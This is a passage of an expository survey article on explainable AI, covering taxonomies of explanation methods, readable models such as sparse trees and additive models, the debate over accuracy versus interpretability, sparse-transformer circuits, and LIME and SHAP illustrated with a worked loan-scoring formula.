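# Dimensions of explainable AI: transparency, generalisability and granularity of explanations

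## What an explanation of a model is, and three ways in which methods differ

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. A model is a function that takes an input, such as the details of a loan application or the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a score or a label. The separate quantities in the input are called features. A training procedure produces the function by adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. A small model may have five parameters that fit on one line. A large neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic units, has millions or more, and a person learns almost nothing by reading them. Researchers call such a model a black box, and they also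 use the term for a model whose owner keeps its workings hidden.

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) dates the abbreviation XAI to 2004. It became popular after the US defence research agency DARPA adopted it. The European Union's data protection law, in force since May 2018, then gave companies a legal reason to care about explainability.

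An explainer is a procedure that takes a model, and often one particular input, and returns an explanation. The explanation may be a number for each feature, a set of if–then rules, a heat map over a photograph, or a similar case from the training data. Pratesi and Guidotti, in *Dimensions of Explanations*, describe an explanation as an "interface" between a person and an AI system that must be both understandable to the person and an accurate proxy for the system. An explanation can easily meet one of these requirements and fail the other. For example, a complete printout of a network's parameters is accurate, but nobody could understand the model by reading it. A simple sentence about why an applicant was a bad risk may have nothing to do with how the model made its decision.

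### Faithfulness

Faithfulness, or fidelity, is agreement between an explanation and what the model computes or does. *Properties of Explanations*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, distinguishes fidelity from accuracy. An explanation has fidelity if it matches the model's predictions, and accuracy if it predicts unseen data well. A faithful explanation is also accurate only when the model itself is accurate.

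*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model for predicting death from pneumonia that assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, but using the model to decide whom to treat first would have put them in danger. A faithful explanation of the model has to report that asthma lowers the predicted risk. A doctor would be right to object, but the problem is in the model, not the explanation. An explanation that listed asthma as a danger sign would look more sensible but would hide the model's fault.

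Faithfulness can be weak, where an explanation matches only the model's outputs, or strong, where it also matches how the model produces them. Two models may make similar predictions from different features, which *Properties of Explanations* calls the Rashomon effect. If two models give the same output for every possible input, no method that uses only inputs and outputs can distinguish them, even if they work differently inside.

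Other things that people want from explanations depend on faithfulness. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) orders these goals by dependence, with faithfulness near the bottom and trust and accountability built on it. That ordering seems right, because trust based on an unfaithful explanation is misplaced. The paper also criticises researchers for still using one label for quite different properties, ten years after Lipton wrote that interpretability had no formal technical meaning.

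### Three questions to put to a method

Transparency is how well a person can follow a model's workings without a separate explainer. A decision tree with six yes-or-no questions about an applicant serves as its own explanation. A model that nobody can follow needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after training.

An explainer's *generalisability*, or portability, is whether it works on other kinds of model. A model-agnostic explainer needs only to feed inputs to a model and record the outputs, so it works on anything that makes predictions. A model-specific explainer needs the internals of one kind of model, such as the splits of a tree, the activations of a neural network (the intermediate values its units compute), or the network's gradients (how fast the output changes as each part of the input changes). Robnik-Šikonja notes in *Explanation of Prediction Models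 with ExplainPrediction* that gradient-based methods work only on neural networks, whereas methods that perturb the input and record the effect work on any model.

The granularity of an explanation has two parts. The first is the range of behaviour it describes, which can be a single prediction (a local explanation), the model's behaviour on a defined group of inputs (a regional one), or its behaviour over all inputs (a global one). The second is the size of the units it uses, from single pixels to words and whole concepts.

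In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) describe a three-way trade-off between the simplicity of an approximation, the size of the domain it describes and the accuracy of the description. They compare most explainers to Newtonian physics, which is good enough for everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. Engineers know roughly where Newtonian physics stops working, but the recipient of a local explanation usually doesn't know how far it holds beyond the case it explains. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticised the field for generally avoiding the work of finding out.

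### Where the distinctions come from

Much of this vocabulary is older than the deep-learning boom. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on turning trained networks into readable rules. The earliest method dates from 1988, and research was active through the 1990s before it declined and later revived. In a 1995 survey, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle sorted these methods by the expressive power and quality of the rules, the computation the algorithm requires, and two properties whose names are still used, translucency and portability.

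Translucency had three categories. A "pedagogical" method treats the network as a black box and learns rules from its outputs. A "decompositional" method extracts rules for every hidden and output unit and joins them into rules about the whole network. An "eclectic" method examines the units but writes rules that go straight from inputs to outputs. Today's distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific explainers is much the same.

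Portability is less clearly defined. In the 1990s, the concern was that many methods placed special requirements on the network they were meant to explain. Duch's *Understanding the data* lists several, including RULEX, which needs a special network that keeps some of its weights fixed during training, and BRAINNE, which adds extra inputs to the network and retrains it. A portable method had no such requirements. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe the modern equivalent inconsistently, at one point likening portability to the split between intrinsic and post-hoc explanation, and at another calling it a special case of the split between model-agnostic and model-specific tools.

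Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec applied the terms "translucency" and "portability" to prediction models in general in a 2018 book chapter, which *Properties of Explanations* summarises. Translucency is how much an explainer relies on looking inside the model, such as at its parameters, and portability is the range of models it can explain. An explainer with access to the internals has more information but works with fewer models. The list of properties also includes "representativeness", the number of cases an explanation covers, which ranges from one prediction to the entire model. The list covers transparency only indirectly, by counting linear regression, which people can interpret by reading it, as a highly translucent method of explanation.

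Lipton made transparency a property of the model and contrasted it with post-hoc explanation. Transparency answers the question "how does the model work?", whether for the whole model, its parts or its training algorithm, while post-hoc explanation answers "what else can the model tell me?" Lipton illustrated the difference with people, who explain their decisions all the time, though nobody thinks these explanations reveal the algorithms of the brain. Lipton added that the division is not absolute, because some post-hoc techniques try to establish what individual parameters do, which is part of how the model works.

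The words "local" and "global" have changed meaning. El Mekkaoui and colleagues record that one early survey of rule extraction called pedagogical methods global and all others local, using "local" to mean starting from single units of the network. "Local" now refers to single inputs, so a reader who moves between the two literatures can easily be misled.

### Rival classifications

*A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) examines eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that propose, contain or refer to a taxonomy, and finds four approaches. Taxonomies sort methods by how they work, by what they produce, by conceptual dimensions, or by a mix of all three. The conceptual taxonomies share three core dimensions, which match the three questions above: stage (whether a model is readable from the start or explained afterwards), applicability and scope.

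The agreement does not extend to particular methods. LIME, which fits a simple stand-in model around one prediction, appears in four of the papers under "surrogate model", "explanation by simplification", "feature importance" and "explaining with surrogates". Each paper names a different stage of the same procedure, in which LIME perturbs the input, fits a surrogate to the results and reads feature importances off the surrogate. The papers also disagree about DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, two explainers for neural networks that trace a prediction back to the input. One taxonomy classifies DeepLIFT as perturbation-based and integrated gradients as gradient-based. Another describes integrated gradients as working by perturbation and DeepLIFT as exploiting the network's structure. This conflict is harder to reconcile because both taxonomies are describing the mechanism, not emphasising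 different parts of it.

Speith rightly criticises the mixed taxonomies most. They treat "visual explanation" and "local explanation" as mutually exclusive, but a heat map of a single photograph is both. Two of them also rule out local and visual explanations for model-specific methods, although gradient-based heat maps are model-specific and provide explanations that are both local and visual.

Other papers merge dimensions that should stay separate. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) classes global interpretability under transparency and local interpretability under post-hoc methods. This scheme has no category for a post-hoc explanation of a whole model, which is what most of the rule extractors of the 1990s produced. *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) more defensibly treats model-specific and model-agnostic as subdivisions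 of post-hoc explanation only.

Schwalbe and Finzel reviewed over 70 surveys and described more than 50 of them in detail. Their taxonomy treats portability, translucency and transferability as three names for one thing, the explainer's dependence on the model's internals. This works as a rule of thumb, but their own examples show that two explainers can need the same level of access to a model's internals and still differ in how widely they apply. Sensitivity analysis, which uses the gradient at a given input, and Deconvnet, which runs activations backwards to the pixels, both need this access. Sensitivity analysis accepts any type of input feature, while Deconvnet requires a convolutional network (the standard design for images) and image inputs.

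The word "transparent" is also ambiguous. Speith avoids it because a network whose weights are all public is transparent in the everyday sense, even though nobody can understand it. In Lipton's sense, a model is transparent if a person can follow it, and open access alone is not enough for that.

Speith also names fidelity as a dimension that the taxonomies leave out. Speith considers model-agnostic explainers more at risk of low fidelity because they ignore the model's internals. This argument rests on how the methods are built, so it does not show that any given model-specific explainer is faithful.

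### Six methods on the three dimensions

The following well-known methods show how far the dimensions vary independently. A sparse decision tree is a model made of a few yes-or-no questions. SHAP splits one prediction into a numerical contribution from each feature. Grad-CAM highlights the areas of an image that raised a convolutional network's score for a class. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes as one feature varies. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's activations as a few features from a large dictionary.

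| Method | Must the model be readable? | Models it works on | What one explanation covers | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse decision tree | Yes, the tree is the model | Only itself | The whole model; one path covers one case | Questions about features |
| LIME | No | Any | One prediction | Words, image patches or table columns |
| SHAP (general version) | No | Any | One prediction | Input features |
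| Grad-CAM | No | Convolutional networks | One prediction | Areas of an image |
| Partial dependence plot | No | Any | The whole model, one or two features at a time | Input features |
| Sparse autoencoder | No | Neural networks with accessible activations | One layer over all inputs; the active features cover one case | Learned features |

Post-hoc methods cover every combination of applicability and scope. LIME is model-agnostic and local, the partial dependence plot is model-agnostic and global, Grad-CAM is model-specific and local, and the autoencoder's dictionary is model-specific and global. We therefore can't infer how much an explanation covers from the fact that its explainer works on any model. This supports Speith's view that the dimensions are "mostly independent".

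A transparent model's explanation cannot be used for another model, because the explanation is the model itself. Speith handles this by saying that applicability concerns only post-hoc methods, while Schwalbe and Finzel call transparent models "always model-specific"; the choice makes little difference. A model-agnostic method can still be applied to a transparent model. For example, running LIME on a decision tree while ignoring that it is a tree is a good way to find errors in LIME's explanations, because they can be checked against the tree.

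Model-agnostic explainers record only inputs and outputs, so they cannot identify a neuron or a circuit, meaning a small group of units and connections that suffices for one behaviour. Scope and transparency also constrain each other. Speith points out that a very large decision tree may be unreadable as a whole even though any single path through it is easy to trace. A model can therefore be transparent for one case but opaque overall. Anyone who can follow the entire model can follow each prediction, so a model that is transparent overall is also transparent for every case.

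People most often ask for a short explanation that accurately covers the whole of a complicated model, but such explanations are rare because of the trade-off that Mittelstadt and colleagues describe. A partial dependence plot, for example, stays short by averaging over all the features it does not show.

### A model small enough to check by hand

Suppose a lender scores loan applications with this formula, where a higher score is better:

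f = 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4

The feature x1 is the size of the requested loan relative to the average. It follows a standard normal distribution, so 0 is an average loan and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The feature x2 is +1 if a guarantor has signed and −1 if not, and x3 is +1 for a homeowner and −1 for a tenant. For both features, the two values are equally likely. Savings, x4, follow a normal distribution with mean x3 and variance 1, so homeowners average +1 and tenants −1. The features are otherwise independent.

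We will explain the score of an applicant with the values (1, 1, 1, 2), which represent a fairly large loan, a guarantor, home ownership, and savings one unit above what is typical for a homeowner. The score is 3·1·1 + 1 + 2·2 = 8. The average score across applicants is 0 and the standard deviation is about 4.7, so this is a strong application.

The formula has two awkward properties, both common in real models and their data. First, loan size and guarantor interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Each extra unit of loan size raises the score by 3 when there is a guarantor and lowers it by 3 when there is none. Second, home ownership and savings have a correlation of about 0.71, although the formula adds them separately.

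## Models that can be read directly, and what they cost in accuracy

The lender's formula needs no explainer, because anyone with the applicant's four values can work out the score on paper. Most people would call it transparent, but they may mean different things by the word. Lipton distinguished three meanings, and a model can be transparent in one sense but opaque in another.

### Three senses of transparency

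*Simulatability* means that a person can take in the whole model at once. In practice, given an input and the parameters, the person can work through every calculation in a reasonable time, as we did for the applicant who scored 8. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude, which is still a wide range.

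*Decomposability* means each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. In the lender's formula, the 2 in front of savings means each extra unit adds two points. Even a model with only three terms can fail this test if its inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered, because a reader could do the sums without knowing what the terms stand for.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Training a linear regression model provably converges to a single solution, even on a new dataset, but deep networks have no such guarantee.

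Later authors have changed the third meaning. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2021) defines algorithmic transparency as understanding the procedure that produces a model's output. Its example is k-nearest neighbours, which labels a new case by looking up the most similar stored cases. It also arranges the three meanings as levels. A linear model with a few readable predictors is simulatable, one with too many is only decomposable, and one that people need mathematical tools to analyse is only algorithmically transparent.

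The levels are useful, but they don't fit Lipton's definitions. A neural network with five parameters is simulatable even if nobody knows why training produced those values. A linear regression on ten thousand features has a well-understood training procedure, but the model is too large for a person to read.

### Sparse linear models and sparse trees

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. In a sparse linear model, most of the weights are zero. The standard way to get one is the lasso, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty λ·Σ|wi|, where wi is the weight on feature i. Raising λ pushes more weights to exactly zero, which removes their features from the model.

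*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) treats sparsity as a useful measure of readability for structured data, because people can handle only about five to nine items at once. By that standard, a model with 200 nonzero weights is not simulatable, although each weight still has a meaning.

The meaning of a weight also depends on which other features the model includes. Lipton notes that a linear model may associate vaccination with a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its features also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. The lender's formula gives home ownership a weight of 1. If the lender deletes the savings column and refits the model, the weight rises to 3, because homeowners tend to have more savings and ownership now acts as a proxy for savings. Both models are easy to read, but anyone who takes the weight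 as the value of owning a home will get a different answer from each.

A decision tree gives the same prediction to all cases that reach the same leaf, or end point. A large tree can be unreadable even when each path through it is short, so Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) capped the depth of the trees in their benchmark at six in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. Such a tree can have up to 64 leaves, but each case passes through at most six questions.

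CART, the classic method for training decision trees, dates from 1984 and is greedy. It picks the best single question, splits the data, repeats this within each part and prunes the result. It never checks whether a worse first question would have led to a better tree. Methods such as GOSDT (Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees) search over whole trees instead. They minimise the error rate plus a fixed penalty for each leaf, so with a penalty of 0.01, an extra leaf must correct at least 1% of the cases to be worth adding. The search discards groups of trees once it proves that none of them beats the best tree found so far. Recent versions use a black-box model to guide the search, which saves a lot of computation.

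The term 2·x4 in the lender's formula rises steadily with savings, but a decision tree can only approximate that rise in steps, and every extra step needs another leaf. A tree that followed the formula closely would be far harder to read than the formula.

### Additive models and the trouble with pairs

A generalized additive model (GAM) has a curve for each feature where a linear model has a straight line:

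g(E[y | x]) = β0 + s1(x1) + s2(x2) + … + sm(xm)

Here E[y | x] is the expected outcome for a case with features x, β0 is a constant, and each s is a curve that depends on only one feature. The link function g leaves the expected outcome unchanged when the model predicts a quantity, and converts a probability to log-odds when the model predicts a yes or no. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) builds its curves by boosting, adding many small decision trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that remain. A reader can plot every curve, read off each feature's contribution and add up the contributions.

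This works only if the features act separately. The best additive approximation to the lender's formula is x3 + 2·x4. It leaves out loan size and guarantor because the effect of each averages to zero across all applicants. It captures 13/22, or 59%, of the variance in the scores. It gives our applicant a score of 5 with or without a guarantor, while the true scores are 8 and 2.

The usual remedy is to add surfaces for selected pairs of features, sij(xi, xj), which turns a GAM into a GA²M. A single surface for loan size and guarantor would make the model of our lender exact. But adding surfaces makes a model harder to read in two ways, according to *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026). First, the prediction no longer splits into one contribution per feature, since the 3 points from the product belong to loan size and guarantor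 jointly. Second, no single plot shows a feature's full effect. On a dataset of bike rentals, a reader had to combine one curve with seven surfaces to see the effect of the hour of day.

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, raises the more basic objection that practitioners cannot interpret the surfaces a GA²M learns, or check them against what is known in the field, because the surfaces have irregular contours and sharp local fluctuations. This is true even when each surface is drawn as a contour plot, which is why researchers count GA²Ms as readable. EBM's default settings allow five times as many pairwise terms as there are features, so a model with 20 features could need 100 of these plots. In Lipton's terms, the model splits into parts, but the parts have no intuitive meaning. Koike supports the objection with example plots but did not test it on readers.

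Koike's remedy is to restrict each surface to a single smooth hill or valley over two features and let training choose the pairs. On the bike data, a model with 15 of these shapes had a typical error of 66.0, compared with 99.8 for an EBM without pairs and 49.4 for an EBM with them. The simple shapes therefore achieved about two thirds of the error reduction that the EBM got from adding pairs. On California house prices, they did slightly worse than an EBM without pairs.

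*Interpretability-by-Design* proposes a different remedy, the Conditionally Additive Local Model (CALM), which gives a feature several curves and a simple rule for choosing between them. For the lender, loan size would have a line with slope +3 for applicants with a guarantor and one with slope −3 for those without, which is exact and needs no surface. In tests on 24 datasets, CALMs never did worse than a GAM and matched or beat an EBM with pairs on more than half, but they needed about eight more curves than a GAM. In a study, 25 participants answered questions more accurately from CALM plots than from the heat maps of a GA²M. This is one of the few pieces of direct evidence that one "readable" model is easier to read than another.

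A feature's own plot may not show its effect, a problem the paper acknowledges and calls a hidden jump. In our example, the guarantor's plot would be flat because the model uses the guarantor only to choose the line for loan size. A reader who looked only at that plot would conclude that guarantors don't matter, yet our applicant would lose 6 points without one. The published plots mark hidden jumps with a dotted line.

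### The dispute over accuracy

Many researchers believe that readable models generally predict less well. The statistician Leo Breiman, who helped invent CART, wrote in 2001 that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods", and gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. DARPA's call for research on explainable AI included a chart showing accuracy falling as explainability rises. In *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) still describe the field as divided between people who see an inverse relationship between accuracy and interpretability and people who think it is uncommon in practice.

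Rudin, the best-known critic of the idea that this trade-off is necessary, calls it a myth. The DARPA chart was not based on data, and its axes had no units. Rudin argues that complex classifiers and much simpler ones often show no significant difference in accuracy on structured data with meaningful features. For example, US courts use COMPAS, a proprietary tool that requires more than 130 inputs, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. A model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate.

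Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models and finding and fixing errors in the data. A benchmark on a fixed dataset cannot measure this benefit, so it may understate the value of a readable model.

In Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, these observations get a theoretical explanation. It rests on the Rashomon set, the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. For a class of models H with best member h*, a loss L and a tolerance ε,

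R(ε) = { h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε }

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of open problems in the field, explains that the tolerance can be a fixed number or a percentage of the best loss. Breiman had used the existence of many equally good models to argue against statisticians who thought their model revealed how nature worked. Rudin uses it against Breiman's other claim, arguing that if there are very many good models, some of them are probably simple.

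*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) set out to prove that accurate simple models exist before anyone searches for them, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a compact version of the argument. Suppose every complex model lies within a distance δ of some simple model. Fit as many balls of radius δ as possible into the Rashomon set, with their centres at least 2δ apart. Each ball contains a simple model, so the set contains at least as many accurate simple models as balls. A larger Rashomon set has room for more balls, and therefore for more of these models.

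Rudin argues that noise makes the set large. If the outcome is partly random, measured losses vary more and models do worse on new data. The analyst responds by choosing from a more restricted class, and a larger fraction of that class then performs about equally well. Rudin therefore limits the claim to noisy problems, such as predicting arrests or illness. She accepts that very complex networks dominate in problems like recognising a chair in a photograph, where the same photograph always gets the same label. However, *Interpretable Machine Learning* reports image networks with readable components that were as accurate as unconstrained ones.

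The argument is sound, but it depends heavily on the assumption that a simple model lies near every complex one. No additive model lies near the lender's formula, for instance. Suppose the lender wants to predict the profit on a loan, which equals the score plus random noise. The best additive model has an expected squared error 9 points higher than the formula's, however much noise there is. With a noise variance of 180, the increase is only 5%, so the additive model enters the Rashomon set if the tolerance is 5% of the best loss. With little noise, it falls outside the set. Noise makes the interaction relatively less important and harder to detect, but the additive model still treats applicants with and without a guarantor alike.

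The two sides also disagree about what counts as simple. Rudin suggests that Breiman was thinking only of linear models and CART trees, and she also counts additive models and optimised trees as simple if they fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. This seems a fair reply to Breiman, but Koike's objection applies to some of the same models. If an EBM needs dozens of jagged surfaces to match a black box's accuracy, that is weak evidence that readable models can be as accurate as black boxes.

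### What the comparisons measured

To measure how much less accurate readable models are than black boxes, a study has to run both on the same data, but many studies run only one kind.

Billa and colleagues carried out what they believe is the most extensive comparison of readable models to date, on 137 regression datasets, where the target is a quantity, and 79 classification datasets with two classes. They compared 12 different methods, which they count as 16 because four were used for both tasks. They made up to 50 attempts to find good settings for each method, and took the median score over four held-out test sets.

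The regression models had a clear ranking, with EBM first. Next came symbolic regression (which searches for a formula much like the lender's), an additive model that learns its curves with neural networks, and the lasso with polynomial terms. Plain linear models, single trees and k-nearest neighbours came last. This order mostly held when the researchers tested the models on a range of target values left out of training, although trees and the polynomial lasso fell in the ranking.

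On classification, EBM scored slightly higher than the other models and naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic method) clearly lower, but the rest overlapped, so there was no stable ranking. Dataset properties such as size and noise, used to predict how hard a dataset would be, explained 64% of the variation in average scores for regression and 28% for classification. Someone who needs a readable classifier will have to train several and compare them.

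*Interpretable Machine Learning* gives a rule of thumb that if very different algorithms perform similarly on a dataset, a simple and accurate model may well exist. The rule applies to one dataset at a time, whereas the overlap here is between scores across 79 datasets. On individual datasets there was still a noticeable gap between the best and worst methods, so the overlap does not show that the Rashomon sets are large.

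The results for trees fit badly with Rudin's view that CART's greedy training gave trees their poor reputation. On these datasets, GOSDT's optimised trees were much smaller than the greedy ones, and so easier to read, but they took about 100 times as long to train and their predictions were slightly worse. The greedy trees had tuned settings, which made them a stronger baseline than default CART trees.

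Billa and colleagues are too broad when they describe the longer training as an "interpretability tax" on models that aim for sparsity. The lasso is sparse, but it trained faster than most of the other methods and predicted about as well as ordinary linear regression. The longer training comes from searching through a huge number of possible trees or formulas. Because the study included no black box, it does not show whether readable models are also less accurate than black boxes.

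A 2025 study by Kruschel and colleagues compared additive models with black boxes. Billa and colleagues describe its results as strong evidence against the presumed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but note that it covered a narrower selection of datasets and left out other kinds of readable model. They also found it counter-intuitive that its scoring system ranked decision trees low on interpretability. Any conclusion about the trade-off depends on how both quantities are measured, and there is no accepted measure of interpretability.

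Koike's tests included two black boxes, a neural network and XGBoost, a popular method that adds up many decision trees. On California house prices, an EBM with pairwise terms had an error of 0.462 and the better black box 0.469, so choosing the readable model (if we grant that the EBM is readable) did not reduce accuracy. On the bike data, which has strong interactions, the EBM was clearly less accurate, with an error of 49.4 against 40.6 for the better black box. Koike ran XGBoost with its default settings, so tuning might have widened the gap.

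Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, try to make neural networks for tabular data readable. They train a sparse autoencoder on the last hidden layer of an ordinary network, then describe each learned feature with a rule, such as "unmarried, under 38 and fewer than 12 years of education". The final prediction is a weighted sum of these features.

On seven datasets, this network scored about the same as the ordinary network it was built on. XGBoost beat it on six of them. The gap in macro F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, was usually 0.02 or less, but it was 0.064 on Covertype, a large dataset about forest types. Single decision trees did worse, trailing XGBoost by 0.07 on average.

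Elhadri and colleagues call the network fully interpretable, but this is an overstatement. A reader has to inspect about three active rules per decision for a spam dataset, but an average of 115 for Covertype, which therefore has the least readable model as well as the largest loss of accuracy. The rules are also post-hoc descriptions. One rule for an income dataset covers only 24% of the cases that strongly activate its feature, and some features have no rule but still affect the prediction.

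Tabular foundation models are a newer kind of black box. They are large networks that researchers train in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables. The user supplies a table of labelled cases and a new case, and the network predicts the label without further training. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replace the last step of such a network with a weighted average of the labels in the table:

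ŷ = w1·y1 + w2·y2 + … + wn·yn

The modified network predicts by averaging over past cases, giving more weight to those it places closer to the new one. A loan officer could see which past applicants determined a prediction and how much each one counted. On 55 datasets, the network performed on par with existing foundation models. However, only the averaging is readable, because the distances come from a large transformer and the officer cannot tell why it puts two applicants close together.

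| Study | Datasets | Black boxes on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Billa and colleagues | 216 | None |
| Kruschel and colleagues | A narrower selection | Yes |
| Koike | 6 | XGBoost, neural network |
| Elhadri and colleagues | 7 | XGBoost, random forest, neural network |
| Miftachov and colleagues | 55 | Tabular foundation models |

Rudin is right that readable models of tabular data need not lose much accuracy. The claim that they usually lose none is harder to defend. When features interact strongly, readable models are measurably less accurate than black boxes, and those that come closest to black-box accuracy tend to be the hardest to read.

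### Language models

A language model predicts the next piece of text, called a token, and nobody has built a competitive one that a person can read. Most of its individual weights and units have no clear meaning. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied what happens when training forces a transformer, the standard network design for language, to use very few connections.

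Their method resembles the lasso in its aim, but sets the number of nonzero weights directly. After each training step, it keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts with a dense network and gradually reduces the number of weights it keeps, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each unit can then read from and write to only a few others, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many units.

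The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze every other unit at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models with comparable pretraining loss (the error in predicting tokens during training). Removing only the circuit for a task severely damaged performance on that task.

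The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention head, the part of a transformer that copies information between positions in the text, locates the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. A person can follow these steps, so the circuit is simulatable even though the full model isn't.

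Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. A correct prediction about untested inputs is much better evidence of understanding than a plausible diagram, and the full model did make these mistakes, as did dense models of similar ability.

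However, the evidence covers only simple cases. The researchers chose three tasks for close study because their circuits looked simple, and spent about a working day on each. Circuits for harder tasks still contain units with several roles. Circuit size is also only a stand-in for readability. Freezing units at their average is a weaker test of faithfulness than replacing them with the varied values they take in normal use.

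When the total number of parameters is fixed, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting text. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights recovers some of this lost ability and also shrinks the circuits, because training has more possible connections to choose from.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up those blocks. Gao and colleagues think some of the inefficiency is fixable, but they do not expect sparse models of this kind ever to match dense ones. They had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and they hope to reach the ability of GPT-3,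 OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters.

This result is a hard case for the Rashomon argument. Rudin counts language among the problems without noise, for which the argument gives little reason to expect an accurate simple model. That classification is questionable for next-token prediction, where the outcome is random by Rudin's own definition because the same text can continue in many ways. A better explanation is that the argument's other assumption fails, because language models store a great deal of detail and no known class of simple models comes close to reproducing what they do.

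Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to study a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside it, with small layers called "bridges" that convert one model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridges, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Used this way, the sparse model is a tool for explaining the dense model rather than a replacement for it, and the accuracy of the bridges limits how faithful its explanations can be.

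## Explainers that work on any model

Model-agnostic explainers need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they would still work if the lender kept the formula secret. Suppose the lender keeps it secret but lets us submit invented applications and see their scores. We also have records of past applicants, so we know how common each combination of features is.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME relies on the fact that a complicated function often looks nearly straight up close. It makes altered copies of a case, gets the model's output for each one, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits the results with a small linear model, whose coefficients are the explanation.

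Formally, LIME searches a class of simple models for the g that minimises

L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g)

Here L is the squared difference between g and the model f, weighted by closeness πx, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The original version simply forbids more than K features. It chooses K of them with the lasso and then fits their coefficients by least squares. The weight of a copy z of the case x is

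πx(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

Each copy of a document is missing some words, and each copy of a photograph has some patches greyed out. The explanation can therefore use words or patches even if the model works on numbers that mean nothing to a person.

Suppose we vary our applicant's loan size and savings but keep the guarantor in every copy. The score then rises by 3 for each unit of loan size, so LIME's slope for x1 is 3. If half the copies have no guarantor and all copies count equally, the slope is 0 because the score rises with loan size in one half and falls in the other.

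Weighting by distance gives slopes in between. A copy without a guarantor is 2 units further away along x2, which multiplies its weight by w = exp(−4/σ²). With many samples, the slope is 3·(1 − w)/(1 + w). A kernel width σ of 0.75 gives a slope of 3.0, a width of 1.5 gives 2.1, and a width of 3 gives 0.7. The slope therefore depends on the kernel width, and a reader who sees only the slope can't tell which width produced it.

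LIME's default width is (3/4)√n for n features, according to *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), which gives 1.5 for the lender. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a much smaller width of 0.1, with 200 samples. At that width, the formula above gives a copy one unit away a weight of e^(−100), so the copy has practically no influence.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of their method. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of image patches can explain the label, because the tone covers the whole image. And if the model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

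### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. Our applicant's score is 8 and the average is 0, so SHAP divides 8 points. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) took the rule for dividing them from game theory. Lloyd Shapley had proposed the rule in 1953 as a way for a group of players to share a payoff.

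Imagine revealing the applicant's features one at a time and noting how far the expected score moves at each step. The movements depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders. For a model with d features, the contribution of feature i is

φi = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

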